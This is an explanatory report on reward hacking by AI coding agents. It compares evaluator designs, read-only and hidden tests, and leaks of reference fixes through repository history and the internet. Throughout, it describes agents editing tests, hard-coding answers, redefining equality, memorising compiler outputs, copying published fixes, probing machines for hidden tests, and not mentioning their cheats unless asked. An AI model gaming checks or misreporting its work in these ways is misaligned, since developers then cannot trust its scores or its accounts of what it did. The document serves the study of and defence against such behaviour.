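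The share of faked tasks also does not measure whether a repair is fair to honest work. In MLE-bench, a submission now has to beat the gold-medal threshold instead of equalling it. In one competition the threshold was already 1.0, the highest possible score, so the exploit's perfect submission missed the gold medal. Wang and colleagues count this as a successful repair, but an honest perfect submission would miss the medal too.

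### A leaky and a strict evaluator

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, scored the same Python solutions in two ways. Each task was to write a function that takes text and returns text. Their "leaky" evaluator puts the agent's files in a folder with up to ten tests and runs pytest there. Instead of using pytest, the "strict" evaluator loads the solution in a separate process, calls the function with the same test inputs and compares each returned value with the expected output.

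Hu and colleagues study three known tricks that work on the leaky evaluator. An agent's code can end the test program early with a signal of success, before it records a failure. The strict evaluator counts this as a failure because it receives no returned value. The code can also return an object that compares as equal to everything, since Python lets an object define its own equality. The strict evaluator compares text instead, so that definition has no effect. The agent can also add a configuration file that changes the reported results, as in SWE-bench, but the strict evaluator never loads it.

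The difference matters when developers use the score as a reward. Hu and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 programming-contest problems. Models earned four points for passing the leaky evaluator and up to one more for correct formatting. The strict evaluator's results did not affect the reward. In runs where the prompt described the three tricks, the share of solutions that passed the leaky evaluator rose during training, while the share that passed the strict one stayed near zero. Telling the models not to use such tricks delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it.

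The strict evaluator still relies on the test cases to distinguish a solution from a list of answers, so a program that stores the expected outputs for known test inputs passes both evaluators. In a second set of runs, the models learned about the testing environment from synthetic documents instead of the prompt. Some solutions by the two Qwen models passed the strict evaluator in these runs, mainly because they contained stored answers. Calling the function with new inputs would expose such programs.

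The gap between the two pass rates misses such programs, and the strict evaluator can reject a solution for unrelated reasons. Hu and colleagues therefore count a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contains one of the three tricks, passes the leaky evaluator and fails the strict one. They inspected 400 confirmed cases by hand and agreed with every label, but this check could not find hacks that their definition leaves out, such as stored answers.

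Hu and colleagues also trained no model on the strict score. Their results show that the strict evaluator exposes tricks learned elsewhere, but not how well it would work if models were rewarded on its score. Stored answers would already earn a reward under the strict evaluator. Hu and colleagues recommend checking final submissions with an evaluator that does not share the weaknesses of the one used for the reward.

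### Frozen files, a frozen process and a frozen verdict

These cases call for a more exact definition of a frozen evaluator. Its files are frozen if they match what the developers wrote when the tests start. Its process is frozen if the agent's code cannot change how the evaluator's programs behave while they run. Its verdict is frozen if the agent can affect the result only through the quality of its work, not by writing or altering the record of which tests passed.

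SWE-bench Verified freezes some of the files. The repaired SWE-bench Pro also protects the process that reads the test results by running it outside the container. But this process reads a log that pytest printed while the agent's code was running. If the log contains false passes, the process will produce the wrong verdict even though it reads the log correctly.

The strict evaluator's verdict is harder for the agent's code to change because the code only supplies an answer, such as "42", and the evaluator decides whether it is right. This works only if the comparison and the expected outputs stay outside the process that runs the submission. Otherwise, the agent's code could read the expected outputs or change the comparison.

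That arrangement suits contest problems, where a program reads text and prints text. It is harder to apply to SWE-bench, because many tests of real projects examine the program from within. The Django test described earlier, for example, checks how the framework passes on a password. To freeze the verdict, developers would have to rewrite such tests to observe the program from outside, where some details of its behaviour may not be visible.

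A frozen verdict also doesn't prevent test leakage. The repaired MLE-bench keeps its private answers out of the agent's container and grades submissions elsewhere after the agent has finished, but BenchJack still won gold medals in 74 of 75 competitions. The supposedly private answers came from data that the competition site Kaggle had already published, and the container kept its internet connection because some agents needed it to reach their language models. The exploit was therefore able to copy the labels and submit them, and the grader scored them correctly.

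## Read-only tests and hidden tests in three coding experiments

Making tests read-only stops an agent from weakening them, but the agent can still read them and write code that fits those particular checks. Hiding the tests prevents both, but it takes away information that an honest programmer would use. Three benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 give evidence on the benefits and drawbacks of each choice.

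### Tests that contradict the task

Passing the tests does not normally show whether an agent solved the task or cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes most of this doubt by changing the tests in existing tasks to contradict the written specification. Zhong and colleagues instruct the agent to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if it finds a faulty one. Since no correct solution should pass, they count every pass as cheating, and the ideal pass rate is 0%.

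In a "one-off" task, a single test expects a wrong value. For example, one function must count certain integers in a range, and the altered test expects 3 for a range where the right count is 2. In a "conflicting" task, the correct check remains, and a second check expects a different result for the same input.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote these changes. For tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on the reference solution and on the unrepaired code, and discarded any test that either passed. This left 349 tasks of each kind. They made another 103 of each kind from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, but could not check these in the same way because the problems came without standard solutions.

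The check could not distinguish a test file that doesn't compile from a valid impossible test, because both fail with every patch. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, left out 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the altered test files were broken. An agent can hardly pass such a file without repairing it, so including these tasks probably made the original cheating rates too low, especially where the agent cannot edit the tests.

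Some solutions that pass may also not be cheating. In one task from the astronomy library Astropy, an error message should name a missing attribute instead of the property that tried to use it. The altered test searches the message for both names. A message that mentioned both would pass, but it is debatable whether it would violate the specification.

With editable tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated in four ways: they edited the tests, wrote special cases for the tested inputs, redefined what counts as equal, or stored information between calls so that the same input gave different results. In the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the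 four methods in more than 14% of theirs. *Hodoscope* (2026), which automatically groups the actions in agents' transcripts, also found three of these methods in GPT-5's runs: edited assertions, special cases and stored information.

Not all of this behaviour is clearly cheating. *ImpossibleBench* describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly fixed a bug in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, ran the tests and recognised that one assertion was wrong. It then reversed the assertion, against its instructions, and reported the change in its final summary. A developer might welcome that from a colleague, but has more reason to worry when rewarding an agent for passing tests, because the agent has changed the tests that determine its reward.

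### Editable, read-only and hidden tests

Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access to the tests on the SWE-bench tasks. In the first, agents could read and edit the tests. In the second, they could only read them, and the evaluator reversed any edits before scoring. In the third, they could not see the tests at all.

Read-only access worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It was less effective against models that cheated in their own code, since special cases and altered comparisons work equally well when the test files are locked. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to near zero for all models, but it also lowered their scores on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access restored those scores. Zhong and colleagues recommend either hidden or read-only tests where feasible.

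The near-zero rate is due in large part to how the tasks were built. An agent that can't see the altered test cannot know that it requires 3 instead of 2, so it will fail however willing it is to cheat. The result shows that the agents could not recover the tests' contents, but not that hiding the tests made them more honest. According to Zhong and colleagues, most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from code that the agent had made more general to cope with unexpected tests.

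The difference between reading tests and editing them is clearer with newer models. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three Claude models on the LiveCodeBench tasks with editable tests and up to three submissions.

| Model | One-off tasks passed | Conflicting tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 0 of 60 |

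Every cheat was a special case in the solution, and no agent submitted an edited test, so read-only tests would not have stopped any of the cheats. The special cases also explain the zeros in the last column, because a special case cannot return two different answers for the same input.

Ghosh recorded 55 cheats, including those in runs where a notice warned the agents of monitoring. In 16 of them, the agent read the test file and wrote the special case into its first version, before running any tests. Hiding the test file would have prevented these 16 cheats, but limiting how often an agent may run the tests would not have.

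These rates are not directly comparable with those of Zhong and colleagues, because prompts greatly affect how often models cheat. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the strictest of four prompts reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated in 33% of tasks. When Ghosh added one sentence telling Sonnet 5.5 not to write special cases for tests, its cheats on 60 one-off tasks fell from 22 to one, with no loss of honest passes on the original tasks. An instruction can greatly reduce cheating with almost no downside, but the effect depends on the model, and training that rewards passes may weaken it.

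Impossible tasks also can't show how often an agent cheats when it could succeed honestly, which matters because most coding tasks used for training are meant to be solvable. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* treats this as a separate question.

### Held-out cases compared with a judge

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark first published in November 2025, uses 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, most of which can be solved honestly. The workspace contains the problem, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs them, all of which the agent can edit. Before the agent starts, the software removes a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, and the agent does not know that these held-out cases exist.

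Gabor and colleagues tested three commercial agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared three detectors. The first flags a submission that passes all the visible test cases but fails a held-out one. The second flags any change to the test files, including deletion. The third is a language-model judge that receives the problem and the final code. People then reviewed the flagged submissions.

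The reviewers separated reward hacking, such as storing the expected answers in the code, from heuristics. A heuristic gives correct answers for many inputs but does not solve the problem in general. One heuristic solves small inputs properly and returns 0 for all large ones, because 0 is the usual answer.

The official tests for nine problems were wrong or rejected some valid answers. The other 145 problems give the clearest comparison, and the counts below are calculated from the percentages that Gabor and colleagues report for them.

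| Detector | Errors on honest or correct work | Cheats and heuristics missed |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases, all three agents | Flagged 4 of 262 honest solutions that had passed the visible cases (1.5%) | 3 of the 8 hard-coded or heuristic solutions that had passed the visible cases (38%) |
| Changed test files, all three agents | All 6 alarms concerned correct solutions | All hard-coded and heuristic solutions |
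| GPT-5 as judge, Codex and Claude only | 1 false alarm in 290 submissions | None of the 4 hard-coded solutions |

The file detector caught changes to the test files, but its findings were of little use here. Gemini deleted the test script in several runs, each time after a correct solution had passed, possibly because it had learned in training to tidy up. In one other run it edited the script to remove the time limit, but its solution was also correct under the original script. The agents that hard-coded answers did not change the test files, so the detector missed them. The same detector would have caught most of the cheats by Claude models on the impossible SWE-bench tasks.

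The judge missed none of the four cases, but with so few, its true miss rate could be as high as 49% by the Wilson formula used in the experiment by Atinafu and Cohen. Across all 308 submissions by Codex and Claude, including those for the nine flawed problems, GPT-5 missed two cases and raised three false alarms. Gabor and colleagues count twelve true cases, although their totals for each judge are consistent with eleven. They also did not review every submission that the detectors left unflagged, so hacks that all the detectors missed could be missing from these figures.

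Other studies suggest that judges do well on short programs and worse on large ones. Ghosh's judge caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. In three of those five, the agent had fitted its code to a faulty test in the original benchmark, so those flags were partly right. The judges used by Zhong and colleagues caught 86% to 89% of cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. One agent deceived a judge by describing code that contradicted the specification as "backward compatibility". Using a judge's verdict as part of the reward can also teach the agent to write for the judge.

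Held-out cases added little. Hard-coding was rare on solvable problems, and at least two of the four attempts by Codex and Claude failed the visible cases because the agent had stored only some of the answers. The judge caught the others on its own. That left only heuristics for the held-out cases to catch, and they missed three of the six that had passed the visible cases. Gabor and colleagues stopped using held-out cases in their later runs with other models and relied on a judge and on checks for edited files. They still consider held-out cases useful as a cheap first filter for blatant hard-coding.

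### Shortcuts that work on similar tests

The three missed heuristics passed because the held-out cases came from the same collection as the visible ones. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer for a share p of the inputs that the collection's authors tend to write. If the evaluator draws k held-out cases independently from the same source, the shortcut passes all of them with probability

pᵏ.

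A program that has only memorised the visible answers has a probability p close to zero of passing each held-out case, so it fails almost at once. A heuristic with p = 0.95 passes all of ten held-out cases about 60% of the time, and one with p = 0.99 does so about 90% of the time. Adding more cases of the same kind helps slowly, and the heuristic with p = 0.99 still passes all of 100 cases in 37% of attempts. If the tests never include the kind of input on which the heuristic fails, p is 1 and no number of cases will expose it.

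The formula doesn't depend on why a program is wrong. An honest solution that overlooks a rare case can have the same p, and so the same chance of failing, as a deliberate shortcut. The held-out cases flagged four honest solutions, each of which failed exactly one case. Three used an algorithm that was too slow, and one missed an unusual input.

Hidden tests have to differ from the visible tests in some relevant way to expose shortcuts that work on the visible kind. Prasad and colleagues did this by scoring models on records from new sources. For large programs, hidden tests can combine features that the visible tests exercise separately.

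### The gap between visible and hidden pass rates

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks, each to build a complete program. They range from a JSON parser, with a reference version of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a specification and visible tests, most of which exercise one feature each. The hidden tests combine features as a user would. A reference program passes both sets, so the tasks are possible.

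The measure is the difference between the two pass rates,

Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

In the database task, for example, visible tests check separately whether the program can select records, join two tables, group the results and filter the groups. One agent's program passed all of these tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, so

Δ = 1.00 − 0.35 = 0.65,

or 65 percentage points. The agent had written a separate piece of code for each feature. When a hidden test joined two tables and grouped the result by a column from the second, the grouping code could not find that column. This task has only eleven hidden tests, so each one moves the gap by about nine points.

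The largest gap between visible and hidden test results that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail comes from a task to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Codex wrote 2,900 lines that did no real translation. Codex had run the visible test programs through GCC, an established compiler already on the machine, and stored their outputs in a table. When given one of those programs, Codex's compiler identified it by the hash of its source text and produced code that printed the stored output. The compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

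Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines earlier in the same run. AIDE, the search program that directed Codex, compares candidate programs by their visible scores, so it ranked the lookup table higher. Read-only tests would not have prevented this, since Codex did not need to edit a test or interfere with the scoring.

| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap (points) | Main cause of hidden failures |
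|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup-table compiler | 97% | 0% | 97 | Memorised outputs |
| Database with separate features | 100% | 35% | 65 | Features did not work together |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | Accepted invalid programs |
| Genuine 7,900-line compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 | Incomplete program |

The cases Zhao and colleagues report do not support their claim that any positive Δ, which they call the "reward hacking gap", reflects gaming. They say the database program was not a deliberate hack. When they inspected generated programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that did not work together or from overlooked edge cases.

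Claude's C Compiler is even harder to explain under this reading. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under human supervision, and the project used GCC's own test programs, not this benchmark's visible tests. It still had a gap of 14.5 points, because it accepted many invalid programs that a compiler should reject. Such programs make up 61 of the compiler task's 299 hidden tests. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never rejected an invalid one would pass the other 238, or 79.6%. If it also passed all the visible tests, its gap would be about 20 points without any attempt to game them.

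A small gap isn't proof of good work either. Some compilers in the experiment had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all and failed both sets of tests. The gap therefore has to be read together with the hidden pass rate. The genuine compiler was far from finished, but its hidden pass rate of 43% shows that it was much more useful than the lookup table.

The general results are still worrying even if most of the gap between visible and hidden scores comes from poor engineering. Nearly all agents came close to a perfect visible score, but their hidden scores varied widely. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length, but length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.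 Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, and more search did not reliably close them.

### What a failed hidden test cannot settle

A failed hidden test shows that a program is wrong for some input, but not why. The agent may have memorised answers, taken a shortcut it knew was inadequate, misunderstood the specification or made an ordinary mistake. On EvilGenie's 145 sound problems, nine submissions passed the visible cases but failed a held-out one. Two of these contained hard-coded answers, three used heuristics and four were honest attempts.

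An earlier study by Zhao's team, printed with the new one, shows how much the label "reward hacking" can depend on the choice of hidden test. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the program's speed on its own, and the hidden score was the training speed of a full model that used it. The team classified an attempt as reward hacking if only the visible score improved, and 73.8% of attempts met that definition. But a legitimate speedup of one program can make no difference to the full model's training speed if other steps take most of the time.

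How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the developer uses the result. A reward based on hidden tests can treat a cheat and a mistake alike, because neither program works or should earn full marks. A developer who wants to measure how often an agent cheats, or to penalise cheating more heavily than error, needs other evidence. The code often provides it, since a table of stored outputs is easy to distinguish from an unfinished compiler. Asking the agent may also help. When asked for a final report, the agent openly described all 55 of the cheats that Ghosh recorded, but without such a request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52.

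### The price of hiding tests

Agents also use visible tests for honest purposes, since a failed test can reveal a bug or a detail that the specification left out. Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of feedback by comparing a single submission with several, where the agent learned which tests had failed. On average across their models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. This feedback helped agents both to repair their code and to fit it to faulty tests. A developer can't simply weigh one increase against the other, because far fewer of their own tasks will be impossible.

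Hiding tests does the most harm when the specification is incomplete. In some of the nine flawed EvilGenie problems, several answers are valid but the tests accept only one, chosen arbitrarily. An honest agent that cannot see the tests can pass only by luck. With visible tests, Codex hard-coded answers in four of the nine problems and Claude in three. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely to hard-code a valid alternative answer than a wrong one. Hiding the tests would prevent the hard-coding but leave honest agents with an unfair test, so such problems need better tests or a fuller specification first.

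Zhao and colleagues studied the opposite change, adding visible tests that combine features. The gap in the database task fell from 35 points to 9. They attribute this to feedback about failures the agent previously had no reason to fix. Part of the fall could also come from harder visible tests lowering the visible score, which narrows the gap without improving the program. The gap grew by 25 points in the compiler task and hardly changed in several others. More feedback seems to help when the agent can fix a problem but doesn't know about it.

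Another way to keep the feedback is to let agents end a task by flagging it for human attention instead of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues added this option on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on the original tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. In reinforcement learning, flagging would also need its own reward, since an agent that gets no reward for it has little reason to prefer it to a cheat that passes.

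Many developers will want both read-only tests for the agent to work with and a different, hidden set for the score. The lookup-table compiler shows that the timing of the hidden tests matters. Zhao and colleagues ran them only after the search had ended, so they revealed the bad choice too late to prevent it. AIDE would have kept the genuine compiler if it had compared the candidates by hidden score, but repeated scoring against the same hidden set gradually leaks information about that set.

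## Answers left in repository history and on the internet

An agent can copy the fix that the project's own developers published, without seeing the tests or tampering with the evaluator. Because the copied code is correct, its pass rates on visible and hidden tests agree, and its reported metric equals the trusted one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls this "solution contamination" because the agent uses information beyond what the evaluator intended and what a realistic setting would offer, since an engineer working on a new bug has no later fix to look up.

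### Where the fix survives

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench use bugs that developers have already fixed. Most of the projects store their code with Git, which records each saved change as a commit, a snapshot of the whole project. Branches and tags are names that point to particular commits. To set up a task, the benchmark's developers usually download the project with its history and return the files to the commit just before the fix. Gui explains that this leaves the later commits in storage, and that even deleting a branch removes only the name, not the commits. In the environments used to train small coding agents in *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the main branch was typically thousands of commits ahead of the agent's starting point, so the agent could reach the fix without a network connection.

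The fix can also remain outside the repository history. According to *AuraForge* (2026), which trains coding agents on security tasks, developers build the task's environment with the fixed version of the project so that its dependencies install properly. They then roll back only the source files, so installed packages can still contain the repaired code. Python's package installer, pip, includes its own copy of the requests library, so an environment for repairing that library can contain the fix inside pip.

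An agent with internet access may find the fix on the project's own site, in a newer release or in an archive, or it may find the benchmark itself. Jain's June 2026 post for the coding-tool company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an agent that found a copy of SWE-bench with the hidden tests and the reference solution. Another agent had to fix a bug in jq, a data-processing program, but could not reproduce it because the environment contained a newer version. The agent concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug and started looking for the fix.

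### Scores with the leaks open and closed

Jain compared a standard setting, where agents could reach the later history and the web, with a strict one. In the strict setting, Cursor replaced the history with a single commit and restored the original only for scoring. It also blocked network access except to approved package registries, which distribute software libraries. The labels in brackets show how much reasoning the model was set to do.

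| Benchmark | Model | Standard | Strict | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
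| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Cursor sells Composer 2.5, so it has an interest in the comparison. Although Composer 2.5 fell from ninth to last among the 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, Jain uses the findings to argue for benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench.

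Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models hack far more often. The Claude figures fit this, but GPT-5.5 lost slightly less than GPT-5.4. The size of the loss also depends on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro in Cursor's test, whereas *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the same model fell from 57.45% to 50.58% when only later history was removed. Instructions may explain part of the difference. Jain saw more attempts when the prompt told the model to work without stopping. In *Dissecting model behavior*, telling two Qwen models to inspect the history raised the benefit of the leak to 17% and 21%.

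A fall in the score is not the same as the number of copied fixes. Cursor had a language model read all 731 runs of Opus 4.8 (max) on SWE-bench Pro without knowing which had passed. In 57% of the runs, it found that the agent had located the fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% that the agent had taken the fix from the history. Among the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix. Retrieval therefore accounted for

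0.63 × 87.1 = 54.9 points

of the standard score, yet closing the leaks cost only 14.1 points. If chance differences between runs are ignored, the model still solved

(54.9 − 14.1) / 54.9 = 74%

of the tasks for which it had copied a fix.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired version of that benchmark, reports a similar figure from a direct count. A frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%). Copying a fix therefore does not prove that an agent could not have solved the task without it, although the model may have remembered some of those 237 solutions.

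Another revision of the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), blocks code hosts and hides files that reveal the tests. Dan and colleagues cite its result for one model, in which blocking the leaks turned 186 passes into failures and 15 failures into passes. Some of these changes are due to chance, because an agent rarely solves exactly the same tasks twice. But chance alone would produce about as many changes in each direction, and the net loss was 171 tasks. If the comparison covered all 731 public tasks, the score fell by about 23 percentage points.

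### Poolside's weekend jump

Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe how a leak was discovered at Poolside, which develops coding models. They found that the company's Laguna M.1 model had gained 20% (apparently percentage points) on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend of reinforcement learning, reaching about 64%. That score would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. No other benchmark showed a similar jump, which made the researchers suspect reward hacking.

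The task environments still contained the repositories' later history, and the agent had searched it for the reference solution. A user had reported this flaw in SWE-bench Pro the year before. Poolside removed the history outside the current branch and found related flaws in Multi-SWE-bench, SWE-PolyBench and SWE-bench Multilingual. Adams and colleagues do not give the run's score after this fix, so it is unclear how much of the 20 points came from the leak.

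When they reviewed further runs, they found agents looking for the projects on GitHub. Blocking GitHub was awkward because the software that set up the agent and ran the tests also needed it, and because agents have legitimate reasons to use it, such as reading the code of a library that a project depends on. The block still worked well for the SWE-bench family. Agents then tried web archives, another code host and package registries. Not every attempt succeeded, and the two network lookups that Adams and colleagues show both ended in errors. These later searches are therefore better evidence that agents were inclined to look for the projects elsewhere than that they gained anything by it.

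Some searches were hard to classify. For a task about an image-rendering program, an agent found a well-known small renderer on its author's website. The renderer resembled the solution but was not a direct copy. Adams and colleagues do not dismiss this as cheating, since relating a new problem to a solved one is part of software engineering.

They conclude that benchmark design alone cannot stop such searches while agents have network access. This applies most strongly to tasks that need the internet, such as a Terminal-Bench task that requires downloading a video. Developers of bug-repair benchmarks can often turn off network access while the agent works.

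### Searching where there is no answer

Agents still look for leaked answers after the leaks are closed. Gui gave eight models 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, with three runs per task, and tested Claude Opus 4.8 separately as a baseline. He had removed later commits from the repository history, blocked the network and installed few packages. The agents could read the project but not edit it, and had to work out a fix by analysis.

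Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway. Agents typically tried to solve the task themselves first and searched when they got stuck. Some looked for later commits on other branches or tried to reach the project's public site. Others examined Git's raw storage for commits without names, or scanned the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the source code or the hidden tests. Gui did not count routine browsing of the full history or fixes that a model remembered from training.

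MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched in nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7 had a recorded search in only one, a build-system task in which Gui regards inspecting installed packages as normal work.

More models tended to search on harder tasks. Gui measures difficulty by how much the reward varies between repeated attempts at the same task. Two tasks drew no searches, one to correct an email address in a copyright notice and one to add a file-type label, and both were among the tasks with the least variation. The measure is indirect because it identifies tasks at the edge of the models' ability, and a task that every attempt fails also has no variation. The read-only setting may also have encouraged searching, since the agents could not try out a fix.

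Claude Opus 4.8 had only one recorded search, in the same build-system task. Gui infers that recent Claude models no longer behave as early reports described. But Jain found that this model retrieved the fix in most of its SWE-bench Pro runs. The two tests differed in tasks, prompts and access, so Gui's result may be due more to the test conditions than to the model.

In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran three models with publicly available weights on SWE-bench Multilingual, with the network open and with it closed, in environments without later repository history. Closing the network hardly changed how often the agents attempted shortcuts, but it reduced how often they succeeded. Language-model judges found attempts in 61–90% of runs with the network open and 59–91% with it closed, while successful shortcuts fell from 44–79% of runs to 24–34%. Their definition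 of a shortcut is broader than Gui's and includes writing code from memory, which made up nearly all the successes with the network closed.

### Did leaky training teach the habit?

Gui's experiment cannot test his view that models learned to search from leaky training environments. Human engineers also read project histories and newer versions of libraries, so a model could have learned to do this from ordinary examples of software work.

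A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, leaving the later repository history in place for one copy and removing it for the other. If the copy trained with the leak then searched for answers much more often than the other copy on tasks without a leak, the leak would be the likely cause. Applying this explanation to a particular frontier model would also require evidence that its training environments had leaked answers.

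The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who left the repository's later history available to a 9-billion-parameter model during one training run. The share of attempts with a command that reached beyond the starting commit rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200, and the behaviour was worth 0.30 in average reward. This shows that a model can learn the habit from a leak, but they give no comparable rate for a run without the leak and did not test whether the habit continued after they closed it.

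### Removing history and copies

Developers can start by removing the later history. Liu and colleagues detach the agent's files from any branch, delete every branch and tag, remove the links to the original project, clear Git's log of earlier positions and delete the commits that nothing points to. The last step is essential because, as *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) explains, an agent can still open such a commit if it knows the hash. Cursor starts a new history with a single commit, which is simpler but removes the older history that an engineer would normally have.

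A clean-up can fail without anyone noticing. Liu and colleagues let a run continue when one of their clean-up steps fails, so that a slow deletion cannot stop training. In an earlier run, they discovered only after 240 training steps that the clean-up was missing. They now check afterwards that no branches, tags or links remain.

Even older commits can contain hints. In five of the 386 runs audited for *Code Isn't Memory*, the agent had opened an old commit that changed a file also changed by the reference fix. Removing such commits would change the task, so the developers can only detect these runs and exclude them.

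The next step is to remove installed and built copies of the fixed code. In *AuraForge*, the developers exclude a task if its tests cannot run without one of these copies. For example, they can remove pip only if the test command does not use it.

### Restricting the network

Blocking specific sites leaves every unlisted site open, as Poolside discovered. Cursor therefore allows access only to approved package registries. Registries can still leak the answer if they offer newer releases of the project under repair. CAISI observed OpenAI's o3 using a package manager to install the latest version of a library it was supposed to fix, then reading the repaired source. Dan and colleagues allow a connection only to the language model while the agent works, and reopen the network for testing because 32 tasks need downloads then.

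Liu and colleagues block outgoing traffic except for a link to the training system and a controlled route for packages. They enforce the block in the network itself because an agent can change the connection settings inside its own environment. At the start of each run, the software also tries to reach internal addresses of the cloud provider, and the run fails immediately if any of them responds.

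Blocking internet access makes some tasks impossible to grade. The reference tests for nine of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified contact the internet and time out without it. Liu and colleagues excluded these and eight tasks with other defects, leaving 483.

Blocking the network can also lead agents to tamper. Dan and colleagues found that some agents that could not download a library made a fake version outside their submitted patch. Their code passed the tests in the agent's own container but failed in a clean one, where the researchers applied only the patch. A network restriction therefore works best with a separate grading environment, which was also called for in the SWE-bench audit.

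### Setting rules and auditing transcripts

CAISI recommends closing loopholes, stating clear rules in the task prompt, and setting common expectations for each benchmark about what agents may use. Shared expectations also matter for fairness because, as CAISI notes in its *Background*, a benchmark with loopholes penalises models that keep to the intended task.

Ludwig and colleagues tested such a rule. They instructed agents to write an original solution, listed forbidden sources and warned that a violation would disqualify the work. Attempts fell to between 9% and 14% of runs. Pass rates with the network open then came close to those with the network closed and no instruction.

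| Model | Open network | Closed network | Open network with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

A shorter rule at Poolside reduced hacking but did not eliminate it in a model especially prone to hacking. Adams and colleagues still consider the rule useful because it makes a later penalty fair.

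Reading transcripts can reveal whether these measures worked. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes an automatic version of this check for agents whose settings cannot block two common history commands. The developers search the agent's transcript and fail any successful run that contains either command. This takes little effort, but it also fails an agent that only looked at old commits, and it misses other ways of reaching later commits.

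*AuraForge* uses a language model to read each flagged run, decide whether the agent obtained the reference solution and cite the steps that show it. A list of commit titles does not count, because it does not contain the fix. CAISI used a language model to search transcripts of SWE-bench Verified runs and had people confirm each successful case of cheating. Across 498 tasks, CAISI found only two solutions based on newer code, both by o3. These runs date from 2025 or earlier, and CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases.

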